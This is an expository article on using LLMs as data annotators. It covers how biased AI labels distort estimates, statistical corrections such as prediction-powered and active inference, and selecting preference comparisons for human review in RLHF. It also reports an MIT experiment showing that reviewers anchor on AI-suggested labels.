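In a regression, how much labeling errors distort the estimate depends on whether they are related to the things being compared. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records, about half from people taking a new drug, with AI annotators looking for a side effect. The drug's true effect, as a regression coefficient, was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the drug and almost none among the others. It gave 0.37, making the drug look safer than it was. A third, with 93.8% accuracy and the opposite bias, gave 1.43. The least accurate annotator's estimate was the closest to the true effect, though only slightly closer than the third's.

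Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with AI labels. The first was a trial of a literacy programme, in which trained people had scored essays by American first- and second-graders. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight LLMs gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. The second study had found that Russian state television tended to credit officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced this result, while labels from others suggested that the broadcasts tended to blame officials for bad news.

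In the largest test, *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and formulated 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared the conclusions from human labels with those from the labels of 18 LLMs. GPT-4o labels produced a statistically significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. If the two kinds of case are weighted equally, GPT-4o's error rate was 31%, and the smallest models' reached 50%.

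Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because even a shift from just below the threshold for statistical significance to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also no longer current. But better labels may not solve the problem. In one task, conclusions were wrong half the time even though the labels had a weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 93%. Choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results is even riskier. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

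### What a random audit adds

The project with 10,000 posts can discover its mistake by drawing 300 of the 9,000 confident posts at random and having people label them. They should find about 12 errors. Since 300 posts are a thirtieth of the total, this scales up to 360. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × 9,000 × √(0.04 × 0.96/300) ≈ 200.

The project can therefore correct its count from 1,640 to about 2,000, give or take 200. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

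The audit needs blind labelling, because reviewers who saw the AI's labels and left half of the errors uncorrected would find a shortfall of only 180. The MIT experiment, described later, studied this kind of influence. *Who Is the Regression About?* adds that reviewers should not know the outcome the study will compare with the labels, in case it affects their judgment.

A simple random audit can also find too few errors to be useful. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, a random sample of 250 job postings would have contained only about 18 of the AI's misses, spread over ten groups that each needed a separate correction. The audit instead sampled flagged and unflagged postings in every group, and concentrated on the unflagged postings most likely to be misses.

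### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this kind of correction into a general method. People label a random sample of all the items, and the estimate is

(average AI label over all items) + (average of human label minus AI label over the sample).

Suppose the AI annotator also got 400 of the 1,000 uncertain posts wrong, wrongly flagging 200 and missing 200, and nobody corrected them. Its count is still 1,640, or 16.4% of the posts. People label 500 random posts and find 100 abusive ones, while the AI flagged 82 of the same 500. The difference is 18 posts, or 3.6 percentage points, and adding it to 16.4% gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

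The correction works even with a poor AI annotator. A random sample has, on average, the same share of AI flags as the whole collection, so the AI's bias enters the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What a poor annotator costs is precision. The uncertainty depends on how much the differences between human and AI labels vary, and if the AI is bad enough, they can vary more than the human labels do. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the AI's contribution by a number λ:

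(average human label) + λ × (average AI label over all items − average AI label over the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the AI labels. The data determine which value in between gives the most precise estimate.

The method corrects the estimate but not the individual labels, so anyone who also needs to act on particular posts still has to review those posts. For regressions, the right correction depends on whether the AI labels are the outcome or one of the explanatory variables. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for both cases.

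### Giving every item a chance

Random sampling spends most of the labels on items that the AI got right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the model's uncertainty to choose better ones while keeping the estimate unbiased. Every item has some chance of receiving a human label, and uncertain items have a higher chance. The estimate of the average label is

θ̂ = (1/n) × Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

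where n is the number of items, fᵢ the AI label for item i, yᵢ the human label, πᵢ the chance that a person labels the item, and ξᵢ equals 1 if a person does so and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by πᵢ keeps the estimate unbiased. For example, an abusive post (y = 1) that the AI labelled harmless (f = 0) might have a 10% chance of a human label. It contributes 0 if nobody checks it and 1/0.1 = 10 if someone does, so on average it contributes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, its true value. The same holds for every other post, so the AI's errors cancel on average, however many there are and whatever their direction.

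The argument fails if any πᵢ is zero, because no weight can make up for posts that people never check. When people check only the uncertain posts, πᵢ is zero for all the confident ones. The weights also matter for measuring the AI's error rates. If people checked mostly difficult posts, the unweighted error rate would overstate how often the AI is wrong overall, so *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* weights its validation labels by the inverse of the selection probability.

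Zrnic and Candès also work out the best chance, π, of checking each item. The variance of the estimate contains the term (y − f)²/π, averaged over items, and for a fixed budget this is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For yes-or-no labels, that is the square root of the probability that the AI is wrong. In the forum example, the AI is wrong on 40% of the uncertain posts and 4% of the confident ones. The uncertain posts are ten times as likely to contain an error, but should be only about three times as likely to be checked.

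The following table compares four ways to spend 1,300 human labels on the forum posts.

| Use of the 1,300 human labels | Margin of error on the count |
|---|---|
| Label random posts and ignore the AI | ±200 |
| Check all 1,000 uncertain posts and 300 random confident ones | ±200 |
| Label random posts and use them to correct the AI's count | ±140 |
| Check about 34% of the uncertain posts and 11% of the confident ones, and weight the results | ±120 |

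In this example, checking every uncertain post and auditing a few of the others gives a count no better than ignoring the AI. The best plan uses about 960 of the 1,300 human labels on posts the AI labeled confidently, because these outnumber the uncertain posts nine to one and their errors add up. Matching that plan's precision with randomly chosen posts would take about 1,670 labels, so targeting saves a little over a fifth of the labeling.

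Those figures assume that the project knows the error rates. In practice it has to rely on uncertainty scores, which can be low even when a label is wrong. If an abusive post labelled harmless had a 0.1% chance of being checked and a person happened to check it, that one post would add 1,000 to the estimated count. The estimate would still be right on average, but any single estimate could be far off. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based chances with ordinary random sampling. With 1,300 human labels for 10,000 posts, an equal mix gives every post at least a 6.5% chance of being checked, so no single error can count for more than about 15 posts. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) keeps the same estimator but uses the data to choose among sampling rules with equal budgets.

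Zrnic and Candès tested active inference with conventional prediction models and measured how many fewer labels it needed to produce confidence intervals of the same width. In a survey about the 2020 American election, it needed about 25% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference with random sampling. For the relationship between age and income in census data, it needed over 60% fewer. Compared with random sampling and no model, the reduction ranged from about 70% to over 85%. But when they trained the election model on only ten examples, targeted sampling did worse than random sampling. Retraining the model as new labels arrived fixed this.

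### Using an LLM's stated confidence

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to LLM annotators and called it confidence-driven inference. GPT-4o labelled each text and gave a probability that its label was right. As human labels came in, a second model learned to predict GPT-4o's errors from these probabilities, and its predictions set the chance that each later text would go to a person. If GPT-4o is often wrong when it reports 90% confidence, the second model can learn that and send more of those texts to people. The method also uses λ to reduce the influence of unhelpful AI labels.

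They used three existing datasets with human labels. The first had 5,480 online requests, which they used to estimate how hedging and words such as "we" each affected whether people found a request polite. The second had 2,300 news headlines on global warming, which they used to examine whether headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to convey that warming is a serious concern. The third was a sample of 2,000 news articles, for which they estimated the shares that leaned left and right.

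The table shows results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human labels without AI. The last column shows how often a confidence interval based only on AI labels contained the value from the full set of human labels. This should have happened about 90% of the time.

| Quantity | Gain from confidence-driven inference | Gain from random sampling with λ = 1 | AI-only intervals containing the reference value |
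|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Wording and stance on warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

Confidence-driven inference needed between about 250 and 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000, at least 25% fewer. The AI-only results were worst for the headlines, where the estimated relationship was in the wrong direction even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task than on the other two.

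The comparison with random sampling overstates the value of choosing uncertain items because the random method always gave the AI labels full weight, while confidence-driven inference could reduce their weight when they were unhelpful. Giving them full weight caused the negative gains in the third column. Some of the difference between the two methods would probably disappear if both could adjust the weight λ. For right-leaning articles, random sampling did almost as well even with full weight.

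Gligorić and colleagues say that adding AI labels cannot make the estimate worse, since λ can always fall to zero. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover the choice of which texts people label. If the confidence scores are misleading, people may label an unhelpful set of texts, and the estimate may be less precise than one from the same number of human labels on randomly chosen texts.

### Corrected estimates in a larger test

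Baumann and colleagues included confidence-driven inference in their test of 2,361 hypotheses. They also tested the most obvious use of human labels, replacing the AI's labels on the items people checked and leaving the rest alone. When those items were chosen at random, this still produced false positives for 30–38% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Having people check the AI's least confident items instead barely changed that rate. The problem in the forum example therefore seems to be common in real data.

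Confidence-driven inference brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but it missed many more real differences. The miss rate rose by up to 60 percentage points in some comparisons. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a method that declares fewer results significant will also miss more real ones.

Random human labels alone did surprisingly well. With 100 labels, the false positive rate was around 10%. With 1,000, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used AI labels. This seems to conflict with the savings that Gligorić and colleagues report. The conflict may be partly because many of the datasets had only a few hundred or a few thousand texts. A sample of 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of such a dataset, so AI labels could add little. Correction should help more in a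 project with 100,000 texts and 1,000 human labels.

### Dividing labels among tasks

A project often has to estimate several quantities on one budget, such as the share of abusive posts on each of 50 forums or the average answer to each question in a survey. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide human labels among these estimation tasks. Each task has an importance w, a cost per label c and a difficulty A, which is the variance left in the human labels after PPI++ makes the best use of the AI's predictions. With n human labels, the variance of the task's estimate is A/n. The aim is to minimize the sum of w × A/n across tasks within the budget.

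One more label reduces a task's variance by about A/n², so each unit of money spent on it buys an improvement of w × A/(c × n²). If this is higher for one task than for another, the project should move money to the first. The best division makes it equal everywhere, which means that n should be proportional to

√(w × A/c).

A task that is four times as difficult should therefore get twice as many labels.

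The difficulties are unknown at the start, so Ye and colleagues estimate them along the way. Every task first gets three human labels. Each new label then goes to the task where it is expected to bring the largest improvement for its cost, and the result is used to update the estimate of that task's difficulty. The calculation adds a bonus for tasks with few labels, so that a hard task isn't overlooked because its first labels happened to make it look easy.

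In a simulation with 100 tasks of varied difficulty, this method used 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels to match the accuracy that equal division reached with 1,000 to 2,000. In a test on real data from a survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers from their profile. The method used only 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels there, and only with budgets of about 2,000 labels or more.

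One reason is that the ideal number of labels grows only with the square root of a question's difficulty. The hardest survey question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, but should have received only about three times as many labels. Most questions differed less than that. Even with the difficulties known in advance, the ideal division would have helped little, since the error with equal division was only about 10% higher.

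The benefit of dividing labels ideally grows slowly as the difference in difficulty between tasks increases. Suppose half of a project's tasks are harder than the other half, and all have the same importance and cost. If the hard tasks are twice as difficult, the ideal division saves 3% of the labels compared with equal division. If they are four times as difficult, it saves 10%, and if they are a hundred times as difficult, it saves 40%.

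Differences in importance and cost can increase the benefit by multiplying the differences in difficulty. If the tasks that are four times as difficult are also four times as important, the saving rises from 10% to 26%. But if the easy tasks are the important ones, the two differences cancel, and equal division is already ideal. Ye and colleagues tested this by assigning invented weights and costs to the survey questions. Their method's error was up to 18% lower than with equal division when only one factor varied strongly, and up to 40% lower when importance, cost and difficulty varied together. It is unclear how often real projects vary this much, since the survey had no actual weights or prices.

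With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, dividing the labels equally among questions worked better on the real survey. The method did worse mainly because of yes-or-no questions. If the first few people all happened to answer yes, the question looked easy, and the method moved on to other questions while its estimate was still poor. The bonus for tasks with few labels was too small to prevent this, but Ye and colleagues found that a larger bonus helped.

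## Choosing which preference comparisons people should label

The methods described so far aim to reduce wrong labels or to estimate a total accurately. Chatbot developers, however, use labels to train a model and care about how it behaves afterwards. A wrong label matters to them only if it changes the trained model, and some wrong labels change it much more than others.

### How comparisons train a chatbot

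Much of this training relies on preference data. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers from a model, then picks the better one. Lambert explains in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use comparisons because nobody can write a precise formula for a good answer, and because it is much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, so it may still be wrong.

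The choices train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that score highly. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model on the choices themselves.

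Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert gives $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract. Old comparisons also become less useful, because training works best on answers from the current model or a closely related one. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $1.30 for a human comparison and one or two cents for one that AI models write and label. Many teams therefore use only AI labels, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

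Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human-labeled and AI-labeled data separately. A few hundred dollars' worth of AI-labeled data was enough for most of the improvement. Human-labeled data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never did so on summaries. Spending $13,000 on a mixture almost always gave worse results than spending it all on the better source. However, the human and AI labels belonged to different conversations, so the study did not test having people label well-chosen comparisons within one dataset.

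### How wrong labels affect the trained model

A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes human preference labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as the reverse. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but consistent ones do not. If an AI annotator favours longer answers, the reward model learns to reward length, and the chat model learns to write needlessly long answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that training the chat model amplifies such errors, because it pushes the model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

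In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published set of human comparisons, and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine accuracy check might not reveal the errors.

Labeling errors seem to do more damage on close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest difference in score between the two answers, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of comparisons, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest difference. This is a reason to send close comparisons to people, if people can judge them.

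### How RLTHF finds suspect labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find AI labels that are probably wrong. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.) The procedure has five steps:

1. An LLM labels every comparison, following a short description of the task and what makes an answer good.
2. The program trains a reward model on these labels.
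3. For each comparison, it subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score, then sorts the comparisons by the difference.
4. People label comparisons near the bottom of the ranking.
5. The program trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, then returns to step 3.

The ranking works if most of the AI labels are right, because the reward model then learns the pattern in the majority. When a label breaks that pattern, the chosen answer's score is only slightly higher than the rejected answer's, or is lower. For example, if the LLM usually prefers accurate answers but once chose an answer with invented facts, the reward model may score the rejected answer higher.

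At the very bottom of the ranking, the reward model's scores contradict the AI labels about as strongly as they support the labels near the top. RLTHF reverses those bottom labels without human review, and people start labeling just above them. RLTHF also leaves some doubtful comparisons out of training, especially in early rounds, and repeats each human label four times so that the more numerous AI labels do not outweigh it.

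Those last two measures were essential. In a test on HH-RLHF that began with labels from GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels but neither measure, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

### Results with simulated people

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 chatbot training comparisons, and on 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the rounds on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the full datasets. People labeled 6% of all the chatbot comparisons and 7% of all the summary comparisons, but about 25% of those in the quarter used for the rounds.

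With GPT-4o as the first annotator, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on chatbot answers and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. The gain on chatbot answers was almost 16 times the gain from the same number of randomly chosen human labels. Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train a small chat model on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's answers to those the same model gave before preference training.

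| Labels used in training | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than human labels for everything, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its removal of noisy examples.

However, the "human" corrections in this experiment came from labels already in the datasets, not from new labelling, and Xu and colleagues had altered those labels first. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed the ones it contradicted (25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels), and treated the result as correct. Many of the reversals were probably improvements, since a chat model trained on the altered chatbot labels had a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for one trained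 on the originals. But the reversals also removed much of the disagreement that makes real preference labels hard to predict.

Real people are far less consistent. Wu's participants matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. If half of the AI labels in a batch of 1,000 suspect comparisons were wrong, perfect reviewers would correct all 500. Reviewers who are right 63% of the time would leave the batch with 630 right labels, a gain of only 130, and RLTHF would then repeat the 370 wrong ones four times each. The method may still be worthwhile with real reviewers, but it probably needs more human effort than the estimated 6–7%.

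### Expected benefit and low confidence

Routing by confidence, as in CoAnnotating, would send people the comparisons on which GPT-4o was least confident. RLTHF looks for labels that don't fit the others, so it can also catch mistakes that GPT-4o made with high confidence, but not those it makes consistently. The reward model learns consistent mistakes and ranks those labels near the top. People check a sample from the top at the start, but it contains less than 0.1% of the data and would reveal only a gross misunderstanding of the task.

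In principle, a project should buy the human labels that most improve the trained model. A label's value depends on whether the AI label is wrong, whether a person would supply a better one, and whether the correction would change what the model learns. RLTHF estimates only the chance of an error and relies on the later rounds for the corrections to affect what the model learns.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate the size of the error as well. They follow the arrangement in *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025), in which people label selected comparisons, an AI labels the rest, and both sets of labels train the model. In their method, called WAPA, a small model estimates the probability p that a given person prefers the first answer. Three stronger models make the same estimate, and μ is their average. The expected squared error of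 the small model's label is

s = μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p².

If both p and μ are 0.5, s is 0.25. If both are 0.95, s is about 0.05. If the small model's p is 0.95 and the stronger models' μ is 0.2, s is 0.72, so people label this comparison first. A rule based on the small model's confidence would have put it near the end.

The formula can also be written as

s = μ × (1 − μ) + (p − μ)².

The first part is the doubt that remains even for the stronger models, and the second is how much the small model differs from them. A project with access to the stronger models could remove the second part by using their labels instead of the small model's, without paying anyone. People would then be most useful on comparisons where the stronger models are unsure or wrong.

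WAPA also accounts for whose preferences a label represents. It gives more weight to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly, and the developer can prioritize a chosen group. Ding and colleagues tested it on simulated people with different tastes, revealing the true labels for 20% of comparisons. They trained a chat model on the resulting labels and measured how well it predicted preferences on new comparisons. WAPA closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. Choosing comparisons by entropy, with the same weights, closed 40–49%.

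WAPA beat the strongest alternative reported by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale of prediction quality. In a small blind test, 13 human raters also ranked answers from the model trained with WAPA above those from models trained with entropy-based or random selection.

Better labels did not always produce a noticeably better model. On two of the datasets, prioritizing a chosen tenth of the simulated people, and those the AI predicted badly, improved the chosen group's labels by about four points. Yet across four settings of these priorities, each measure of the trained model's performance for the people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. A project that judged its selection method by label quality alone would have greatly overestimated how much changing the priorities affected the model.

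### Are the hardest comparisons the best ones to check?

The hardest comparisons may not be the best ones to give people, even though Wu found that errors on close comparisons do damage. A correct label is of little use if the model cannot learn from it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of a preference dataset and measured how badly they predicted the labels in the other half. They called the worst-predicted comparisons difficult. Leaving out the most difficult half of a large dataset raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO.

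Larger models could learn from harder comparisons. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of another dataset, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. The right level of difficulty therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the annotator.

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult comparisons are not mainly labelling errors, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. This makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong. The experiment also did not replace the labels with careful human ones, so it doesn't show whether people could make some of these comparisons useful.

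RLTHF also looks for labels that a trained model contradicts, but it reverses only the most extreme and sends the next most extreme to people. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours hard examples more strongly and trains on the comparisons with the smallest difference in reward, on the grounds that they are the most informative.

Moderately hard comparisons seem a better use of human labels than the hardest ones. The best candidates are those that the AI annotator gets wrong, a careful person can get right, and the model in training can learn from. RLTHF treats a wrong label on a dangerous request like a wrong label on a question of formatting, so a developer worried about safety would have to add the harm each error could cause to the ranking.

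### What careful human labels contribute

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used labels from real annotators to find a reward model's weaknesses. For every human-labelled comparison that the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from a large pool. When the model was right, they retrieved fewer, depending on how confident it was. LLMs then labelled the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, so one human label could influence several AI labels.

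In a test of the first round, having LLMs filter the data without human guidance raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Having people do it raised the score by 2.3. How people worked made a large difference, as a separate test showed:

| What annotators had | Gain in reward model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
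| Also a strict protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The smallest gain may be due to chance, since the sets of comparisons used in the three conditions already differed by up to 0.6 points. A quick human opinion may therefore add very little, and the labels that do help cost more because annotators have to look up facts and run code. These annotators also relied on AI output, although they were not allowed to let it decide for them. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much it influenced them, but the MIT experiment tested this for subjective labels.

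### When people disagree about the selected comparisons

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each comparison. Their preferences conflicted on 39% of the comparisons in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Most of the disagreements analysed involved matters of taste, such as how long or technical an answer should be, or prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the analysed disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

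Extra labels help little when people are closely divided over which answer is better. If 60% of people prefer answer A, one annotator will choose it 60% of the time, and a majority of five will choose it only 68% of the time. If 90% prefer A, one annotator is usually enough.

Recording only the majority choice also hides how divided the annotators were. If 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, Bradley–Terry training on everyone's choices should give A a slight lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Training on the majority label alone pushes the lead as high as the model allows. However, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models treated divided comparisons much like clear ones even when trained on every annotator's choice. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer distinguished them better.

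A project can also try to avoid selecting these comparisons. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate a reward model's epistemic uncertainty from its aleatoric uncertainty. Their method sends a comparison to a stronger AI judge if it is unlike the training data, but not if the two scores are merely close, because close scores can reflect real disagreement. Choosing comparisons this way gave more accurate preferences than sending the same number at random.

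The same reasoning applies to human reviewers, but close scores do not prove that people are divided. A reward model may also score two answers similarly because it has missed a factual error in one of them, which a careful reviewer could find. Before deciding how to treat close comparisons, a project could have several people label a small sample without seeing the AI's choice. If the reviewers mostly agree, more human labels are likely to help. If they split, the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow, or train it to allow for both views.

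## The MIT experiment: reviewing AI labels for subjective themes

Reviewers must judge an item independently for their disagreement to show that people read it differently. In assisted review, they all see the AI's label first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an MIT experiment that measured how much this changes the labels on a task with no single right answer.

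The experiment used 200 quotes from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022 about the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 themes for these conversations, such as mistrust of vaccines, unmet needs, and the influence of family and friends on health decisions. A quote could have several themes or none. Five crowdworkers labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and in a preliminary test the agreement between workers was low or medium, depending on the theme.

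A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw the labels that GPT-4 had given the same quotes, presented in different ways:

- as a list of suggested tags below the quote
- as the same list, with a note that the tags came from AI
- as highlighted options among the possible answers.

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain list with suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1 70B. They also repeated the control and the GPT-4 list with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, which had a codebook of 41 themes. By the preprint's count, 410 people took part, each in only one group. (In the conference abstract, Schroeder and colleagues give 350.)

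### How the suggestions changed the labels

Workers adopted most of the labels they saw. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose, averaged over the New York quotes. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
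| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the suggestions produced the most unanimous choices (38%). Telling workers that the list came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found it. Llama's suggestions were somewhat less popular; a majority of workers adopted 65% of them.

Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may account for much of the difference, so the experiment is stronger evidence that suggestions didn't save time than that they slowed workers down. AI may save more time when a label takes work to produce. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, by Gu, Li and colleagues, experts extracted details of events from news reports 25% faster with AI help. The MIT workers only had to tick boxes, and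 probably spent most of their time reading and deciding.

Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers. They also thought they understood the task and the community better and could better explain the community's concerns. (In Boston, only three of these four ratings rose significantly.) They did no better or worse on the test questions, which workers failed about 12% of the time overall. Almost everyone had agreed on these questions in the preliminary test, so they could show whether workers were paying attention, but not whether they had become better judges of ambiguous quotes. The extra confidence is therefore not evidence of better labels.

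The suggestions also changed what a researcher would learn about the community. Without them, workers found four quotes in which the speaker based health decisions on data, making this the least common of three personal motivations. With GPT-4's labels listed below each quote, workers found 19, and the theme tied for second. GPT-4 itself applied the theme to 12 quotes, according to an appendix table, though some other figures in that table are inconsistent. If the count is right, workers also applied the theme to at least seven quotes for which GPT-4 had not suggested it, perhaps because earlier suggestions had drawn their attention to it.

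### Why agreement rises when everyone sees the same label

Reviewers who see the same suggestion will agree more even if none of them understands the item any better. Suppose each of five workers, deciding alone, has a 50% chance of choosing a theme for a certain quote. Any two of them agree half of the time, and all five choose the theme only 3% of the time. Now suppose that the AI suggests the theme, and that each worker has a 60% chance of simply accepting the suggestion and otherwise decides as before. The chance that a worker chooses the theme rises to

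0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

Two workers now agree 68% of the time, and all five choose the theme 33% of the time.

Taking a majority vote makes the influence stronger. In this example, the chance that at least three of the five choose the theme rises from 50% to 94%. Majority votes cancel out mistakes that people make independently, but a shared suggestion pushes everyone in the same direction. Adding more reviewers would only bring the result closer to the AI's label.

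Researchers often treat high agreement as a sign that labels are reliable. Schroeder and colleagues point out that after assisted review, researchers are justified in doing so only if they are confident that the model's reading of the theme is more correct than people's.

### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

Assisted review also makes the AI annotator look more accurate than it is, through a circular evaluation:

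1. The AI labels the items.
2. People review its labels and keep most of them, including some they would not have chosen themselves.
3. The project treats the reviewed labels as reference labels.
4. It scores the same AI against them.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that match the reference labels, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

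F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies a theme to 20 quotes and people working alone also apply it to 20, but they agree on only nine. Precision and recall are both 45%, so F1 is 0.45. If people instead see the model's labels first, they might accept seven of the 11 quotes that only the model chose. The reference labels then cover 27 quotes, the model matches 16 of them, and F1 rises to 0.68. People might also overlook seven of the 11 quotes that they would have found alone but the model did not label. F1 then rises to 0.80, although the model's labels have not changed.

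In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The equivalent figures for Llama were 0.44 and 0.79. GPT-4's score rose on 19 of the 20 themes and stayed the same on the other. On health education by community organisations, it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A researcher who had only the higher figure might well trust GPT-4 to label that theme, even though its labels differ greatly from the control group's.

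Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had already found this effect with parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected another student's analysis, a second corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a third corrected the output of the RBG parser. This produced three sets of reference labels. The table shows the share of words that each parser gave the correct grammatical link, measured against each set.

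| Reference labels made by correcting | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored about equally well on the human-based labels, but each came out ahead on labels made from its own output. Neither the students' months of experience with this work nor a form that required them to explicitly approve or correct every word prevented this effect.

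Each parser also did better on labels made from the other's output than on the human-based ones, because the two shared some tendencies. Using one model for suggestions and evaluating a different one therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. LLMs also share tendencies. In the MIT experiment, Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the control group's.

### Did the suggestions make the labels worse?

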